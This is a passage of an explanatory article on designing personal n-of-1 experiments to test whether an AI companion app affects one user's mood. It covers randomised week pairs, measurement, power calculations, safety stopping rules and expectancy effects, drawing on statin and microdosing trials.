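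None of this helps Joan, who wants to test the companion she already has. She can only write down the date of every update she notices or the company announces. Suppose the company replaces the model after her fourth week. Each pair still compares one model with no app, so the update doesn't bias any of the four differences. But her first two pairs average +0.6 and her last two +0.2, so the overall average of +0.4 would describe neither the old model nor the new one. With only two pairs before the update and two after, she couldn't tell whether the update or chance caused the drop. In a trial comparing warm and neutral versions, an update between the two periods of a pair is a bigger problem, because the versions then differ in more than warmth.

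Updates can also upset people. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when their companion's personality changed. Sometimes the companion disappears altogether. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who lost their AI lovers, reports that at least two major platforms removed user-made humanlike characters on 15 July 2026, the day new national rules took effect. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. If this happened to Joan in week five, she should end the trial, because counting the remaining weeks as "no app" would treat a permanent loss as a planned week off.

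Joan also needs to define how much use counts as a week with the app. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to chat for at least five minutes a day in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025, first version), but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. People spent longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes) than with text (4.4), so changing the type of chatbot also changed the amount of use. A minimum ensures that the two conditions differ, and a maximum stops a few very long nights from dominating the result. Ibrahim and colleagues set both, at 7 and 20 turns per conversation. Joan's limits should stay close to her normal use so that she tests her real habit.

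Joan should take her usage figures from the phone's own records, because people are bad at estimating their screen time. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported spending less time on it than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations). ChatGPT's records showed a much smaller difference that was not statistically significant. The two measures aren't perfectly comparable, since fewer people shared their records than answered the survey, and the records omitted other chatbots. Self-report is still useful for what a phone can't record, such as whether she borrowed her sister's tablet.

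### Outcomes that can change within a week

Joan should measure each outcome about as often as it can change. Kirk and colleagues' schedule is a reasonable guide. They measured mood around each conversation, attachment weekly, and loneliness, depression and wellbeing only at the start and end of the month.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that social effects build up gradually. The gap between their two groups in time spent socialising widened over the fortnight. Differences in how competent and autonomous people felt appeared only at the follow-up, two weeks after everyone had regained access to AI. These differences may be due to chance, because the team tested several outcomes. But if the delay is real, the benefit of a week without the app in a trial like Joan's could easily appear two weeks later, during a week with it, and make the app look good.

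Other outcomes take even longer to appear, such as the loss of human contact that *Living with AI Companions* looked for over about a year. Konigorski and colleagues discuss a similar problem in diabetes research, where one common blood test reflects changes over about three months. For outcomes like that, they recommend a group trial or a crossover in which each person gets each treatment once. Joan can at least count how many people she talks to each day.

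Measures of dependence may leave little room to show improvement. Participants in Fang and colleagues' study averaged only 1.45 on a scale of emotional dependence from 1 to 5 after a week with the chatbot, and a light user who already scores 1 can't score any lower.

### One question or a questionnaire

Researchers have tested standard questionnaires, or *validated scales*, on many people, so they know roughly how reliable the scores are and what a typical score is. Several questions about loneliness also cover more of the experience than a single question. But many scales refer to a long stretch of time, which makes them difficult to use in a short trial. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), for example, companion users answered three questions about their loneliness over the previous two weeks.

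Suppose Joan strictly alternated weeks with and without the app and answered those questions every Sunday. Each answer would cover one week of each kind. If she weighted the two weeks equally, her scores would show no difference between the conditions, however large the effect was. She could change the wording to "since last Sunday", but then she could no longer rely on the published figures for a typical score.

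*Beyond Her* (2026), a 14-day study of role-play companions, combined both kinds of measure. Participants rated their momentary mood repeatedly during a week of use, and completed the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire on day 7 and again a week later. The standard PHQ-8 also covers the previous two weeks, so answers on day 7 would include the week before the study began.

A single daily question avoids this overlap and takes a few seconds. One answer is noisy, but averaging removes much of the noise. If Joan's answers are off by about 1 point at random, and independently from night to night, the average of seven is off by about 0.4 (1/√7). Her 6 may be someone else's 8, but that doesn't matter because she compares herself only with herself. Averaging won't help if her use of the scale shifts between conditions, for instance if she answers 5 when she would otherwise have answered 6 in the weeks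 when she misses the app.

If Joan chatted until 8:59 and rated her mood at nine, she would mostly measure how she feels straight after a conversation. Finishing the chat an hour earlier would make the rating a better guide to her evening as a whole. She should rate her mood at the same time in both conditions.

Rating her mood every night may also change it. Joan might notice that she is always low on Tuesdays and do something about it, or she might dwell on feelings that would otherwise have passed. If this has the same effect in both conditions, it cancels out when she subtracts one condition's ratings from the other's. It doesn't cancel if the question makes her think about the app, so that each night at nine she judges whether the chat was worth it. She can reduce the risk by leaving the app out of the wording and by practising for a week before the trial, while the ratings are still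 new to her. A longer list of questions would probably make the problem worse, and by week six she might be tapping through it without reading.

Chatters and colleagues recommend adding a more objective measure where possible. Joan could use sleep recorded by a watch or the number of calls to friends, though neither measures mood. She should name one main outcome before she starts. With ten outcomes, she would have a good chance of finding one that supported what she already believed.

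### New users and established users

Joan wants to know whether to stop using her companion. The effects of stopping could differ from those of starting, even in the same person. If someone who has never used a companion runs a trial to decide whether to start, her first week of use includes the novelty of the app and the effort of learning it, and by the second pair she is no longer a new user. For Joan, a week off means breaking a habit and perhaps missing the companion.

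Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer, whereas the time they spent on it each day made no difference. Long-standing users may differ from recent ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that effects build up over the years, but it suggests that trials of beginners could miss some effects. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had used one ended the month more emotionally dependent on the study's chatbot.

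Recruitment can also exclude the people of most interest. To join Zhao and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT users had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who would refuse that offer is probably more attached than the people who accepted. Asking heavy users to limit their use instead of stopping completely would be kinder and would let more of them take part.

### Safety, privacy and consent

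People who are suicidal or have recently been in a mental health crisis shouldn't take part in a trial like Joan's. The app may be their main support during the night, or it may be making them worse, so a coin toss shouldn't decide whether they have it. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end any conversation and alert the team, and people used it only for technical problems. This is mildly reassuring about short conversations in a general sample, but the researchers say that vulnerable users may face more serious harm.

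According to 凤凰网, the Chinese rules forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Giving a 15-year-old a romantic companion for research would be hard to justify anywhere. Taking away a teenager's existing companion for a week is easier to defend, but it would normally require permission from a parent, who may not know about the companion. But excluding minors would leave a large gap in the evidence. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions.

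Every trial needs a rule for stopping early and someone to monitor the participant. *StudyU* (Konigorski, Wernicke and colleagues, 2022) describes a free platform for n-of-1 trials that hides the results from participants until they have completed a minimum length, so that early results don't influence later answers. Participants have anonymous accounts with no login and can delete their data from the server. Anonymity protects their privacy, but it also means that nobody can phone a participant whose ratings fall sharply. A trial involving mood is safer if one trusted person knows who the participant is and checks the ratings every week.

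That person doesn't need to read the conversations. People tell chatbots a great deal, including things about friends and relatives who never agreed to join a study. To measure use, researchers usually need only the times and the number of messages. At their follow-up, Zhao and colleagues made sharing these records optional, and about a quarter of respondents didn't share them. If the content matters, researchers can analyse it on the participant's own device and collect only the resulting scores.

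Consent is harder to obtain properly when a trial conceals which version of a chatbot is in use. Participants can agree not to know when the chatbot will change, just as patients agree not to know which capsule contains the drug, but only if they know that it may change. Researchers should therefore explain beforehand that the chatbot may become warmer or colder, that they will reveal the order at the end, and that anyone can leave at any time. Although this warning will make some participants look for the changes, that is better than letting someone believe that a companion has suddenly stopped caring about them. Researchers could also reduce the potential for distress by using a new chatbot built for the trial instead of altering a companion the person already loves.

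### Joan's protocol

Joan is 34, has used the same companion app for a year, usually for about 40 minutes an evening, and has had no recent mental health crisis. After a practice week of ratings, she starts an eight-week trial made up of four pairs of weeks. Each pair has one week with the app and one without, and a coin toss decides which comes first. In weeks with the app, she talks to her companion on at least five evenings, for 20 to 60 minutes, and finishes by eight. In weeks without it, she blocks the app on all her devices, uses no other chatbot for company and otherwise spends her evenings as she likes. She may use a chatbot for work in any week. At nine every evening she answers the question "How is your mood right now?" from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good), then notes how many people she talked to that day and how she spent the evening. Her main outcome is the average difference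 in mood between weeks with and without the app across the four pairs, and she will repeat the calculation without the first two evenings of each week. She also completes a loneliness questionnaire before and after the eight weeks, but only as background, because it can't show how weeks with the app differed from weeks without it. Her phone records her minutes in the app, she writes down any app updates, and nobody else reads her conversations. A friend checks the ratings every Sunday, but Joan doesn't look back at them until the end. She stops the trial if she rates her mood at 2 or below for three evenings in a row, has any thoughts of harming herself or wants to stop for any other reason, or if the app closes down. If she has very low mood or thoughts of self-harm, she also contacts her doctor or a crisis line straight away.

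## Setting the length and number of periods

Joan's plan has four pairs of one-week periods. Longer periods would give the app's effects more time to build up while she uses it and to fade after she stops. Shorter ones would let her fit more pairs into the same number of weeks, so one bad week at work would affect the results less. Having both long periods and many pairs would make the trial very long.

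Percha, Baskerville and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Robust N-of-1 Studies for Precision Medicine*, simulated this trade-off for two blood pressure drugs. The better drug eventually lowers blood pressure by 10 points more than the other but takes longer to work, while the weaker drug takes longer to wear off. Each simulated trial lasted 120 days, divided into one to six pairs of periods. With one pair of 60-day periods, the estimated difference averaged 9.7, close to the true 10, but estimates varied widely between trials (standard deviation 5.8). With six pairs of 10-day periods, the estimates varied much less (standard deviation 1.8) but averaged only 6.6, because the drugs were still building up or wearing off for much of each period. The researchers judged two to four pairs best.

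### Alternating, pairing or tossing a coin every day

Strictly alternating one week on and one week off is the simplest order and easy to follow, but it can badly misestimate the effect if the outcome is drifting for some other reason. Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, simulated trials in which the true effect was 3, the outcome also rose over time, and the analysis ignored the rise. Alternating in fixed blocks underestimated the effect by 1.26 on average, whereas two designs that switched at random were off by less than 0.1. The alternating trials also gave very similar estimates, so repeating them wouldn't have exposed the error.

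Joan's randomised pairs limit the damage from drift by comparing neighbouring weeks. They also keep her from spending more than two weeks in a row in one condition. If she dropped the pairs and put six app weeks anywhere in a twelve-week trial, she would have 924 possible orders instead of 64, but one of those orders puts all six app weeks first. Tanious and Onghena describe a compromise in which the researcher draws the order at random but allows no more than two or three measurements in a row under the same condition.

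Joan could also toss a coin every afternoon to decide whether to use the app that evening. Guo and Liang show that, among designs that switch at random, independent fair tosses are best for measuring an effect at one particular delay, such as the effect of tonight's chat on tomorrow's mood. But daily tosses are a poor way to measure the effect of a week of steady use, because Joan would rarely have seven evenings in a row with the app or without it. Estimates from frequent tosses also depend more on guessing correctly how long effects last. In a simulation where effects lasted four time steps but the analysis allowed for three, independent tosses underestimated a total effect of 4 by 1.03, while fixed blocks underestimated it by 0.04.

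Daily coin tosses would suit a trial that alternates between a warm and a neutral version of one chatbot, since the participant can chat every evening. They may suit Joan's trial less well, because she wants to know whether to delete her app, and one evening without it may feel quite different from a week without it.

### The randomisation test

Choosing the order by coin flips gives Joan a simple way to test her result. If the app had no effect, her ratings would have been the same in any order, and only the labels "app" and "no app" would have changed. Under that assumption, she can calculate the difference between her "app" and "no app" ratings for each possible order.

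Her four differences were +0.3, +0.9, −0.2 and +0.6, with an average of 0.4. Swapping the labels in a pair reverses the sign of its difference, so swapping only the third pair raises the average to 0.5. Only that order and the one she followed give an average of 0.4 or more. Swapping all four pairs in each of these orders gives −0.5 and −0.4. Four of the 16 possible orders therefore give an average at least as far from zero as hers, so her two-sided p-value is 4/16, or 0.25. If the app did nothing, she would still have had a one-in-four chance of a result at least this large.

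This calculation is a *randomisation test*. The strongest possible result is one in which every pair favours the same condition. Only the actual order and its mirror image then produce a difference that large, so

smallest two-sided p-value = 2 / 2^(number of pairs)

The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125 with four pairs, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. Joan's four-pair trial could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the app's effect. She needs at least six pairs, and with exactly six, all must favour the same condition, because the next-smallest p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625. Strict alternation would make the test useless, because the only two possible orders give differences of equal size and the two-sided p-value is always 1.

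Many real trials have too few periods to give a small p-value. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (Tang and Landes, 2019) cites two reviews of n-of-1 trials in which the median number of pairs was three, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.25. Tanious and Onghena work through a trial of hormone supplements in a 23-year-old woman whose mood suffered on the contraceptive pill. She took the supplement for three menstrual cycles and a placebo for three, and her mood was slightly better on the placebo. No more than two cycles in a row could be on the same treatment. Only 14 orders met that rule, so even a one-sided test could not have given a p-value below 1/14, or about 0.07.

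A randomisation test doesn't require moods to follow a bell curve, and it keeps the rate of false positives at the chosen level. But it may miss smaller effects, according to *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments*. Joan might accept weaker evidence, since she is making a private decision about an app. In a series of fibromyalgia trials that Tang and Landes reanalyse, patients generally kept taking the drug if the one-sided p-value was 0.15 or lower.

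### How precise six pairs would be

Suppose Joan extends her trial to six pairs, or twelve weeks. She can estimate how precise the result will be before she starts, but she has to assume how much her mood varies. Suppose her daily ratings within a condition have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and an *autocorrelation* (the correlation between one day's rating and the previous day's) of 0.3. Assume also that the correlation fades steadily with each further day, to 0.3² (0.09) after two days, 0.3³ after three and so on.

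The first step is to find how much a week's average varies by chance. If the seven ratings were independent, its standard deviation would be 1.5/√7, or 0.57. Autocorrelation makes it larger, because a low Monday tends to come with a low Tuesday. It multiplies the variance by

1 + 2 × [(6/7 × 0.3) + (5/7 × 0.3²) + … + (1/7 × 0.3⁶)] = 1.68

The standard deviation of a week's average is therefore 1.5 × √(1.68/7) = 0.735. A formula from Tang and Landes gives the same figure. Joan's seven ratings contain about as much information as four independent ones (7/1.68).

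The remaining steps are shorter:

- The difference between two weekly averages has a standard deviation of 0.735 × √2 = 1.04.
- The average of six such differences has a standard error of 1.04/√6 = 0.42.
- The 95% interval extends 2.57 × 0.42, or about 1.1 points, on either side of the estimate.

The multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because Joan has only six differences from which to estimate how noisy her weeks are. The second step treats the two weeks of a pair as independent, although a Sunday in one condition resembles the Monday that follows in the other. Allowing for this only reduces the 1.04 to about 1.01.

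If Joan's estimate were again 0.4, the interval would run from about −0.7 to +1.5, so the app could be doing her moderate harm or a lot of good. The four differences in her earlier table had a standard deviation of 0.47, which is lower than these assumptions imply. But four differences are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and hers are compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 1.7.

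### How many pairs a small effect needs

Joan can also turn the calculation round and ask how many pairs she would need to detect an effect of a given size. A natural benchmark is 0.25 points, the average lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues found straight after conversations with warm chatbots compared with cold ones. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level,

pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.04² / 0.25² ≈ 136

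The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, which statisticians call *power*. With two weeks per pair, the trial would take 272 weeks, or more than five years. Both the app and its user would probably change a great deal in that time.

Shorter trials can detect only larger effects:

| Pairs | Weeks | 95% interval | Effect with an 80% chance of detection |
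|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | ±1.7 | 2.2 points |
| 6 | 12 | ±1.1 | 1.5 points |
| 12 | 24 | ±0.7 | 0.9 points |
| 26 | 52 | ±0.4 | 0.6 points |
| 136 | 272 | ±0.2 | 0.25 points |

The last column assumes a t-test, which relies on bell-shaped noise. With six pairs, the randomisation test is less sensitive because a single pair in the wrong direction prevents a significant result. It would need an effect of about 1.9 points to have the same 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect were 0.25 points, all six pairs would agree only about 5% of the time, compared with 3% if there were no effect.

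These figures depend on the assumed values, so the next table changes one assumption at a time. The table shows the interval for six pairs, and its last two columns are for detecting a difference of 0.25 points.

| Assumption changed | 95% interval | Pairs needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±1.1 | 136 | 5.2 |
| Daily standard deviation of 1.0 | ±0.7 | 61 | 2.3 |
| Daily standard deviation of 2.0 | ±1.5 | 242 | 9.3 |
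| No autocorrelation | ±0.8 | 81 | 3.1 |
| Autocorrelation of 0.5 | ±1.3 | 197 | 7.6 |
| First two evenings of each week dropped | ±1.3 | 183 | 7.0 |
| Whole weeks also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | ±1.3 | 199 | 7.6 |

Even someone with an unusually steady mood would need more than two years. Joan could replace the assumed values with her own by rating her mood for a few weeks before the trial. A single practice week isn't enough, partly because short records make autocorrelation look weaker than it is. Tang and Landes cite an approximation under which a true autocorrelation of 0.3 would be estimated at about 0.2 on average after seven days.

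One person's trial can therefore detect a large individual effect, but not one as small as the usual group average. A trial can still be useful for an effect of 1.5 points because people do miss large effects. For example, the asthma patient in the first McMaster trial had been taking a drug that made his symptoms much worse. If Joan's app were lowering her mood by 2 points, she might well blame work or the weather, and twelve weeks of switching would probably show her that the app was the cause.

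She would learn much less from a result near zero. With an estimate of 0.1 and an interval from −1.0 to +1.2, she could rule out a very large effect but couldn't conclude that the app made no difference. A significant result can also be misleading, because if the true effect is small, a short trial usually reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated the estimate. Percha and colleagues warn that detecting a difference doesn't mean the estimate of its size is accurate.

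Combining people's trials makes it much easier to estimate an average effect. If everyone responded alike, 46 people with three pairs each could supply the 136 pairs in six weeks. *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials* (Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid, 2021) provides formulas for planning such a series. Joan's own effect would still be uncertain unless she responded like the others.

### Why extra ratings don't replace extra pairs

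Joan will have 84 ratings after twelve weeks. If she analysed them as 84 separate trials, her 95% interval would be about ±0.65 instead of ±1.1, which would make her result look more certain than it is.

Autocorrelation is only part of the reason. Joan tosses one coin per pair, and the result determines the condition for 14 days, so a bad week at work still counts against whichever condition it falls in, however often she rates her mood. The last row of the table above allows for these good and bad weeks.

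Frequent ratings still help, up to a point. In one of Percha and colleagues' simulations, with two pairs of 30-day periods, a single reading at the end of each period detected the difference between the drugs 14% of the time. A reading every five days raised this to 76%, and daily readings to 84%. Joan could probably skip some evenings without losing much, though a nightly habit may be easier to keep up.

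*Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials* (Wang and Schork, 2019) compares trials that have the same number of measurements but switch conditions at different rates. The hypothetical trials had 400 measurements and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which would be 0.45 points for Joan. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, two periods of 200 measurements each had 33% power, while 80 periods of five measurements each had 67%. With no autocorrelation, both designs had 85% power. At one rating a day, 400 measurements would take Joan 13 months. The calculations assume that the effect appears in full as soon as the condition changes, which favours rapid switching.

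### Choosing the length

Experiments can use short periods when a treatment's effects fade quickly. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a pricing algorithm on a whole city. Switching every hour for two weeks gives the company 336 periods. The effects of a temporary price rise typically disappear within an hour or two. Nobody knows how long a companion app's effects take to disappear.

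Suppose the app's effect on Joan's mood moves 63% of the remaining way to its full size each day, and fades at the same rate when she stops. Percha and colleagues' simulations use this kind of curve. The table shows five ways to divide twelve weeks. The intervals use the same assumptions as the worked example, so they are slightly too wide for the shortest periods. The last column shows the average share of the full effect Joan would measure if she alternated strictly and kept every day's rating.

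| Period length | Pairs | 95% interval | Smallest p-value | Share of effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 42 | ±0.7 | Below 0.001 | 8% |
| 3 days | 14 | ±0.9 | Below 0.001 | 40% |
| 7 days | 6 | ±1.1 | 0.031 | 71% |
| 14 days | 3 | ±1.9 | 0.25 | 86% |
| 21 days | 2 | ±5.6 | 0.5 | 90% |

With one-day periods, Joan would measure a one-point effect as less than a tenth of a point. With three-week periods, she would measure most of the effect but couldn't tell it from noise. The intervals for long periods are wide mainly because two or three differences are too few to estimate reliably how much such differences normally vary. The true standard error rises only from 0.42 with one-week periods to 0.44 with three-week ones.

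Of the five period lengths, one week works best under these assumptions because the measured effect is largest relative to the width of the interval. If the app's effect came and went within an hour, one-day periods would be better. If it took two weeks to develop, none of the five would work well in a twelve-week trial.

Guo and Liang derive a general rule for trials that switch in fixed blocks. Let K be the number of days on which one day's treatment can affect the outcome, counting the day itself. To estimate the combined effect of several consecutive days of treatment, the best period length is approximately

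K − 1 + √(K − 1)

If an evening's chat can affect Joan's mood that evening and on the next four, K is 5 and the best period length is six days. By Guo and Liang's formula, seven-day periods increase the variance of the estimate by only 4%, but 14-day periods increase it by 71%. Periods shorter than K days are much worse, because the analysis can't separate the effect of that day's chat from the effects of earlier ones. The theory assumes a very long trial, independent noise and an analysis that estimates a separate effect for each delay, so Joan can use it only as a rough guide.

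Seven-day periods have a practical advantage over six-day ones because each includes both a Saturday and a Sunday. Some six-day periods would miss one of those days, which would add noise if Joan is usually happier on days off. A week is a sensible choice for effects that develop over a few days, but the table of pairs suggests that she should run more than four pairs if she can manage it.

### Missed days and dropout

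Forgetting a few ratings matters little. If Joan missed two evenings a week at random throughout a six-pair trial, her interval would widen from about ±1.1 to ±1.2. Losing a whole week is more serious, because it leaves the other week in the pair with no comparison. With five pairs left, the interval would be about ±1.3, and the smallest possible p-value would go back up to 0.0625. Joan could plan seven pairs so that she can lose one and still have six.

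Missed ratings can bias the result if she misses them because of how she feels. Suppose that in a week without the app she feels fairly good on five evenings, at 6.5, and lonely on two, at 4. Her true average is 5.8. If she can't face the question on the two lonely evenings, her recorded average is 6.5, and the trial underestimates the harm of giving up the app by 0.7 points. More ratings on good evenings wouldn't correct this. She could set a second reminder for later the same night and, if she still doesn't answer, record why she missed the rating.

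Even researchers can find it hard to complete experiments on themselves. Daza describes a sleep deprivation trial with eight three-day periods. Each deprived period began with a night of no more than four hours' sleep, followed by two nights of recovery. Although the trial lasted only 24 days and both participants were study authors, just one participant produced enough data for the blood sugar analysis.

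People are more likely to drop out when they have to return to a condition they dislike. Percha and colleagues note that it is hard to persuade participants to go back to a treatment that seemed less effective. Zhao and colleagues' participants had to give up AI only once, whereas Joan would have to give up her companion six times, knowing after the first what it was like. If she quit during a miserable week off, the unfinished pair might be the one that showed the app's largest benefit, and leaving it out would make the app look less helpful than it was.

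Joan should therefore decide before starting how many pairs to run and the minimum number of ratings for a week to count. Tanious and Onghena point out that the randomisation test depends on the number of measurements being fixed in advance. If she stopped as soon as the results looked convincing, she would be more likely to mistake chance variation for an effect. Her safety rules still come first if she feels unwell. If she stops for that reason, she should record when and why, and keep the ratings from the unfinished pair even if she can't include them in the main comparison.

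## When participants know which condition they are in

Joan knows every evening whether she has the app, and this can affect her ratings in two ways. An *expectancy effect* is a real change in how someone feels, caused by believing they are in a given condition. If Joan expects a lonely week without her companion, she may feel lonelier. *Reporting bias* is a change in someone's answers without a change in how they feel. Joan may feel the same as usual but answer 5 instead of 6 because she thinks a week without the app ought to be bad, or because she wants the trial to justify a year of evenings spent chatting. Both would produce the same ratings, so she can't tell from the ratings alone which one occurred.

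### Should belief count as part of the effect?

There is a good argument for counting the expectancy effect as part of the app's effect. If Joan keeps the app, she will always know that she is using it. If looking forward to a chat at seven cheers her up during the trial, it will continue to do so afterwards. A trial that removed this benefit would estimate the effect of using a companion without knowing it, which nobody does.

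The argument is stronger for companions than for pills, because a companion may work partly through what its user believes. According to the philosophy paper *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), people find it easier to feel understood, liked or less alone if they think the chatbot really understands and cares. Blinding hides which version of a chatbot someone has this week, but she can still believe that it cares about her. Warmth may work partly by encouraging that belief. After a month, Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots had raised people's ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points out of 100, compared with the cold ones.

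However, Joan's expectations during the trial may differ from her expectations afterwards. She may dread each week off because she knows she'll miss the app, but a year after deleting it she might rarely think about it. Some people also have good reason to exclude expectancy altogether. For example, a developer deciding whether to make a chatbot warmer needs to know the effect on users who won't know that anything has changed.

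Reporting bias should never count as part of the effect, no matter who is asking. If Joan's answers rise by half a point while her mood stays the same, she hasn't benefited, but she might keep the app because she thinks she has. Ideally she would count the expectancy effect and exclude the reporting bias, but an ordinary mood diary can't separate them, and blinding removes both.

### A simple model

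Suppose a researcher gives Joan a warm version of a chatbot in some weeks and a neutral version in others, without telling her which is which. Let *p* be the chance that she identifies the version correctly. Let the *belief effect* be how much her ratings rise when she believes she has the warm version rather than the neutral one, whether through expectancy or reporting bias.

In a warm week, she believes she has the warm version with probability p. In a neutral week, she believes it by mistake, with probability 1 − p. Belief therefore adds p × belief effect to the average warm week and (1 − p) × belief effect to the average neutral week. Subtracting one from the other gives

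observed difference = true effect + belief effect × (2p − 1)

If the true effect is 0.2 points and the belief effect is 0.6, the results are:

| Chance of a correct guess (p) | Observed difference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

When Joan can only guess at random, belief raises her scores equally in both kinds of week, so its effect cancels out. When she guesses correctly 77% of the time, belief accounts for more than half of the observed difference. When she always knows, the observed difference is four times the true effect.

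In *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) use a similar model to simulate drug trials with 230 patients each. The patients guess their treatment correctly 70% of the time and expect more from the drug than from the placebo. The usual analysis gave an average estimate of 5.69 points when the true effect was 3, and it found a statistically significant benefit in 78% of the simulated trials when there was no true effect.

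The formula assumes that Joan recognises both versions equally well. If she doesn't, 2p − 1 should be replaced by the share of warm weeks she believes are warm minus the share of neutral weeks she believes are warm. The formula also treats belief as all or nothing, although she might be only 60% sure. It also assumes that belief adds the same amount in both conditions, but someone who believes she has the warm version and then gets curt replies may feel disappointed instead of cheered.

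A more serious difficulty is that a participant may guess correctly because the treatment helped her. Suppose the warm version raises Joan's weekly average by 0.5 points, and her beliefs about which version she has have no effect. Her weekly averages otherwise vary by chance as before, with a standard deviation of 0.735. Every Sunday she guesses "warm" if the week was better than her overall average and "neutral" if it was worse.

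She will be right 63% of the time, and the weeks she calls warm will average 1.24 points higher than the weeks she calls neutral. A researcher might conclude from that gap that her belief had a huge effect. If the researcher tried to remove that effect by comparing only weeks with the same guess, the warm version's apparent effect would fall from 0.5 to 0.18. Adjusting for guesses can therefore hide a real benefit.

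### Evidence from statins

SAMSON, a British series of n-of-1 trials, measured how much belief can affect symptoms. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports on 60 people who had given up cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects such as muscle aches. Each person received 12 monthly bottles in random order: four of statins, four of identical placebo tablets and four empty. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone.

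Symptom scores averaged 8.0 in the months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on statins. Symptoms were 8.3 points worse on statins than without tablets, but placebo alone produced 7.4 of those points. The researchers call this share, about 90%, the *nocebo ratio*, after the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm makes people feel worse.

The timing of symptom relief didn't show whether statins were the cause either. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped taking statins and 60% of the occasions when they stopped taking placebo. Someone who deletes a companion app and feels better two days later should be similarly cautious about blaming the app.

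SAMSON needed the months with empty bottles to reach this result. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) compares it with StatinWISE, a trial of 200 patients that alternated statins and placebo but had no months without tablets. StatinWISE also found no significant difference between statins and placebo. Its participants might have had the same aches without any tablets, or expectation might have caused aches with both kinds of tablet. Only a third condition, with no tablets, could distinguish these explanations.

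SAMSON can't show how much of the 7.4 points participants felt and how much they only reported, because they knew when a bottle was empty. Howard and colleagues argue that nocebo symptoms are as real as the sweating of someone threatened by an armed robber. Participants' behaviour gives this some support, since they stopped taking the tablets early in 17% of placebo months, compared with 22% of statin months. But someone who is convinced that a tablet is harmful might also stop taking it after an ordinary ache.

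The team had planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each person. This failed because some people had almost the same symptoms on statins as without tablets, which meant dividing by a number close to zero. The individual ratios averaged 2.2, with a 95% interval from −62 to 67. Joan should therefore report differences in points rather than the percentage of her effect that comes from belief. The individual results were still useful to participants. Six months after the trial, half of the 60 were taking statins again.

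### Evidence from microdosing

Psychedelic microdosing, in which people regularly take doses too small to cause hallucinations, resembles companion use in that enthusiasts choose it for themselves, expect it to improve their mood and judge the results by how they feel. In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021) showed microdosers how to run a blinded trial at home. Participants put their own drugs into opaque capsules and left others empty. They then packed the capsules into weekly envelopes, with codes that only the researchers could read, and shuffled the envelopes.

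A total of 191 people completed the four weeks of capsules. They rated their mood about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale on microdose days than on placebo days. But they also correctly guessed whether they had taken a microdose or a placebo 72% of the time. Chance would have given about 62% rather than 50%, because participants knew that only a quarter of the capsules contained a drug and so could mostly guess placebo.

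The researchers then separated the effect of what people took from the effect of what they believed they had taken. On days when people made the same guess, the capsule's contents made no significant difference to any self-rated outcome except how strongly they felt the drug. In 21 of 22 comparisons between days with the same contents, scores were significantly better when people guessed "microdose". Neither the contents nor the guess made a significant difference to overall performance on computerised tests of thinking.

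Joan's 1.24-point gap shows that this pattern could arise partly because people who felt better guessed that they had taken the drug. Participants recorded each guess after rating their mood, so their mood could have influenced the guess. However, 86% of those who answered a later survey said they had been wondering about the capsule before the researchers asked. They also recognised microdoses mostly by bodily sensations and changes in perception, not by feeling happier, which makes belief a more likely explanation.

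In their 2023 paper, Szigeti and colleagues reweighted data from the first week to imitate a trial in which only half the guesses were right. The difference in mood fell from 6.4 points to 2.7 and was no longer significant, while the difference in energy fell from 11.5 to 6.8 and remained barely significant. Like comparing weeks with the same guess, this adjustment removes part of any real benefit that helped people guess.

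Guessing was easier in a crossover trial of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Van Elk, Fejer and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of psilocybin microdosing on awe and aesthetic experiences*, analysed data from 30 people who spent three weeks on microdoses and three on placebo, with a two-week break between. Of the 30, 20 correctly identified their condition after the first three weeks and 23 after the second, which is the 0.77 in the table of Joan's results. That figure probably understates how much people knew, because they could also answer "maybe", and 23 of the 27 who gave a definite answer were right. Some told the researchers that they had recognised the drug from sweating, a faster heartbeat or a dry mouth.

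People in this trial reported more awe while watching videos after taking psilocybin than after taking placebo, but the difference disappeared when the researchers included expectations in the analysis. This is weaker evidence for a belief effect than it may seem, because the researchers used a single score for each person's expectations before the trial, and a score that is the same in both conditions can't by itself explain a difference between them.

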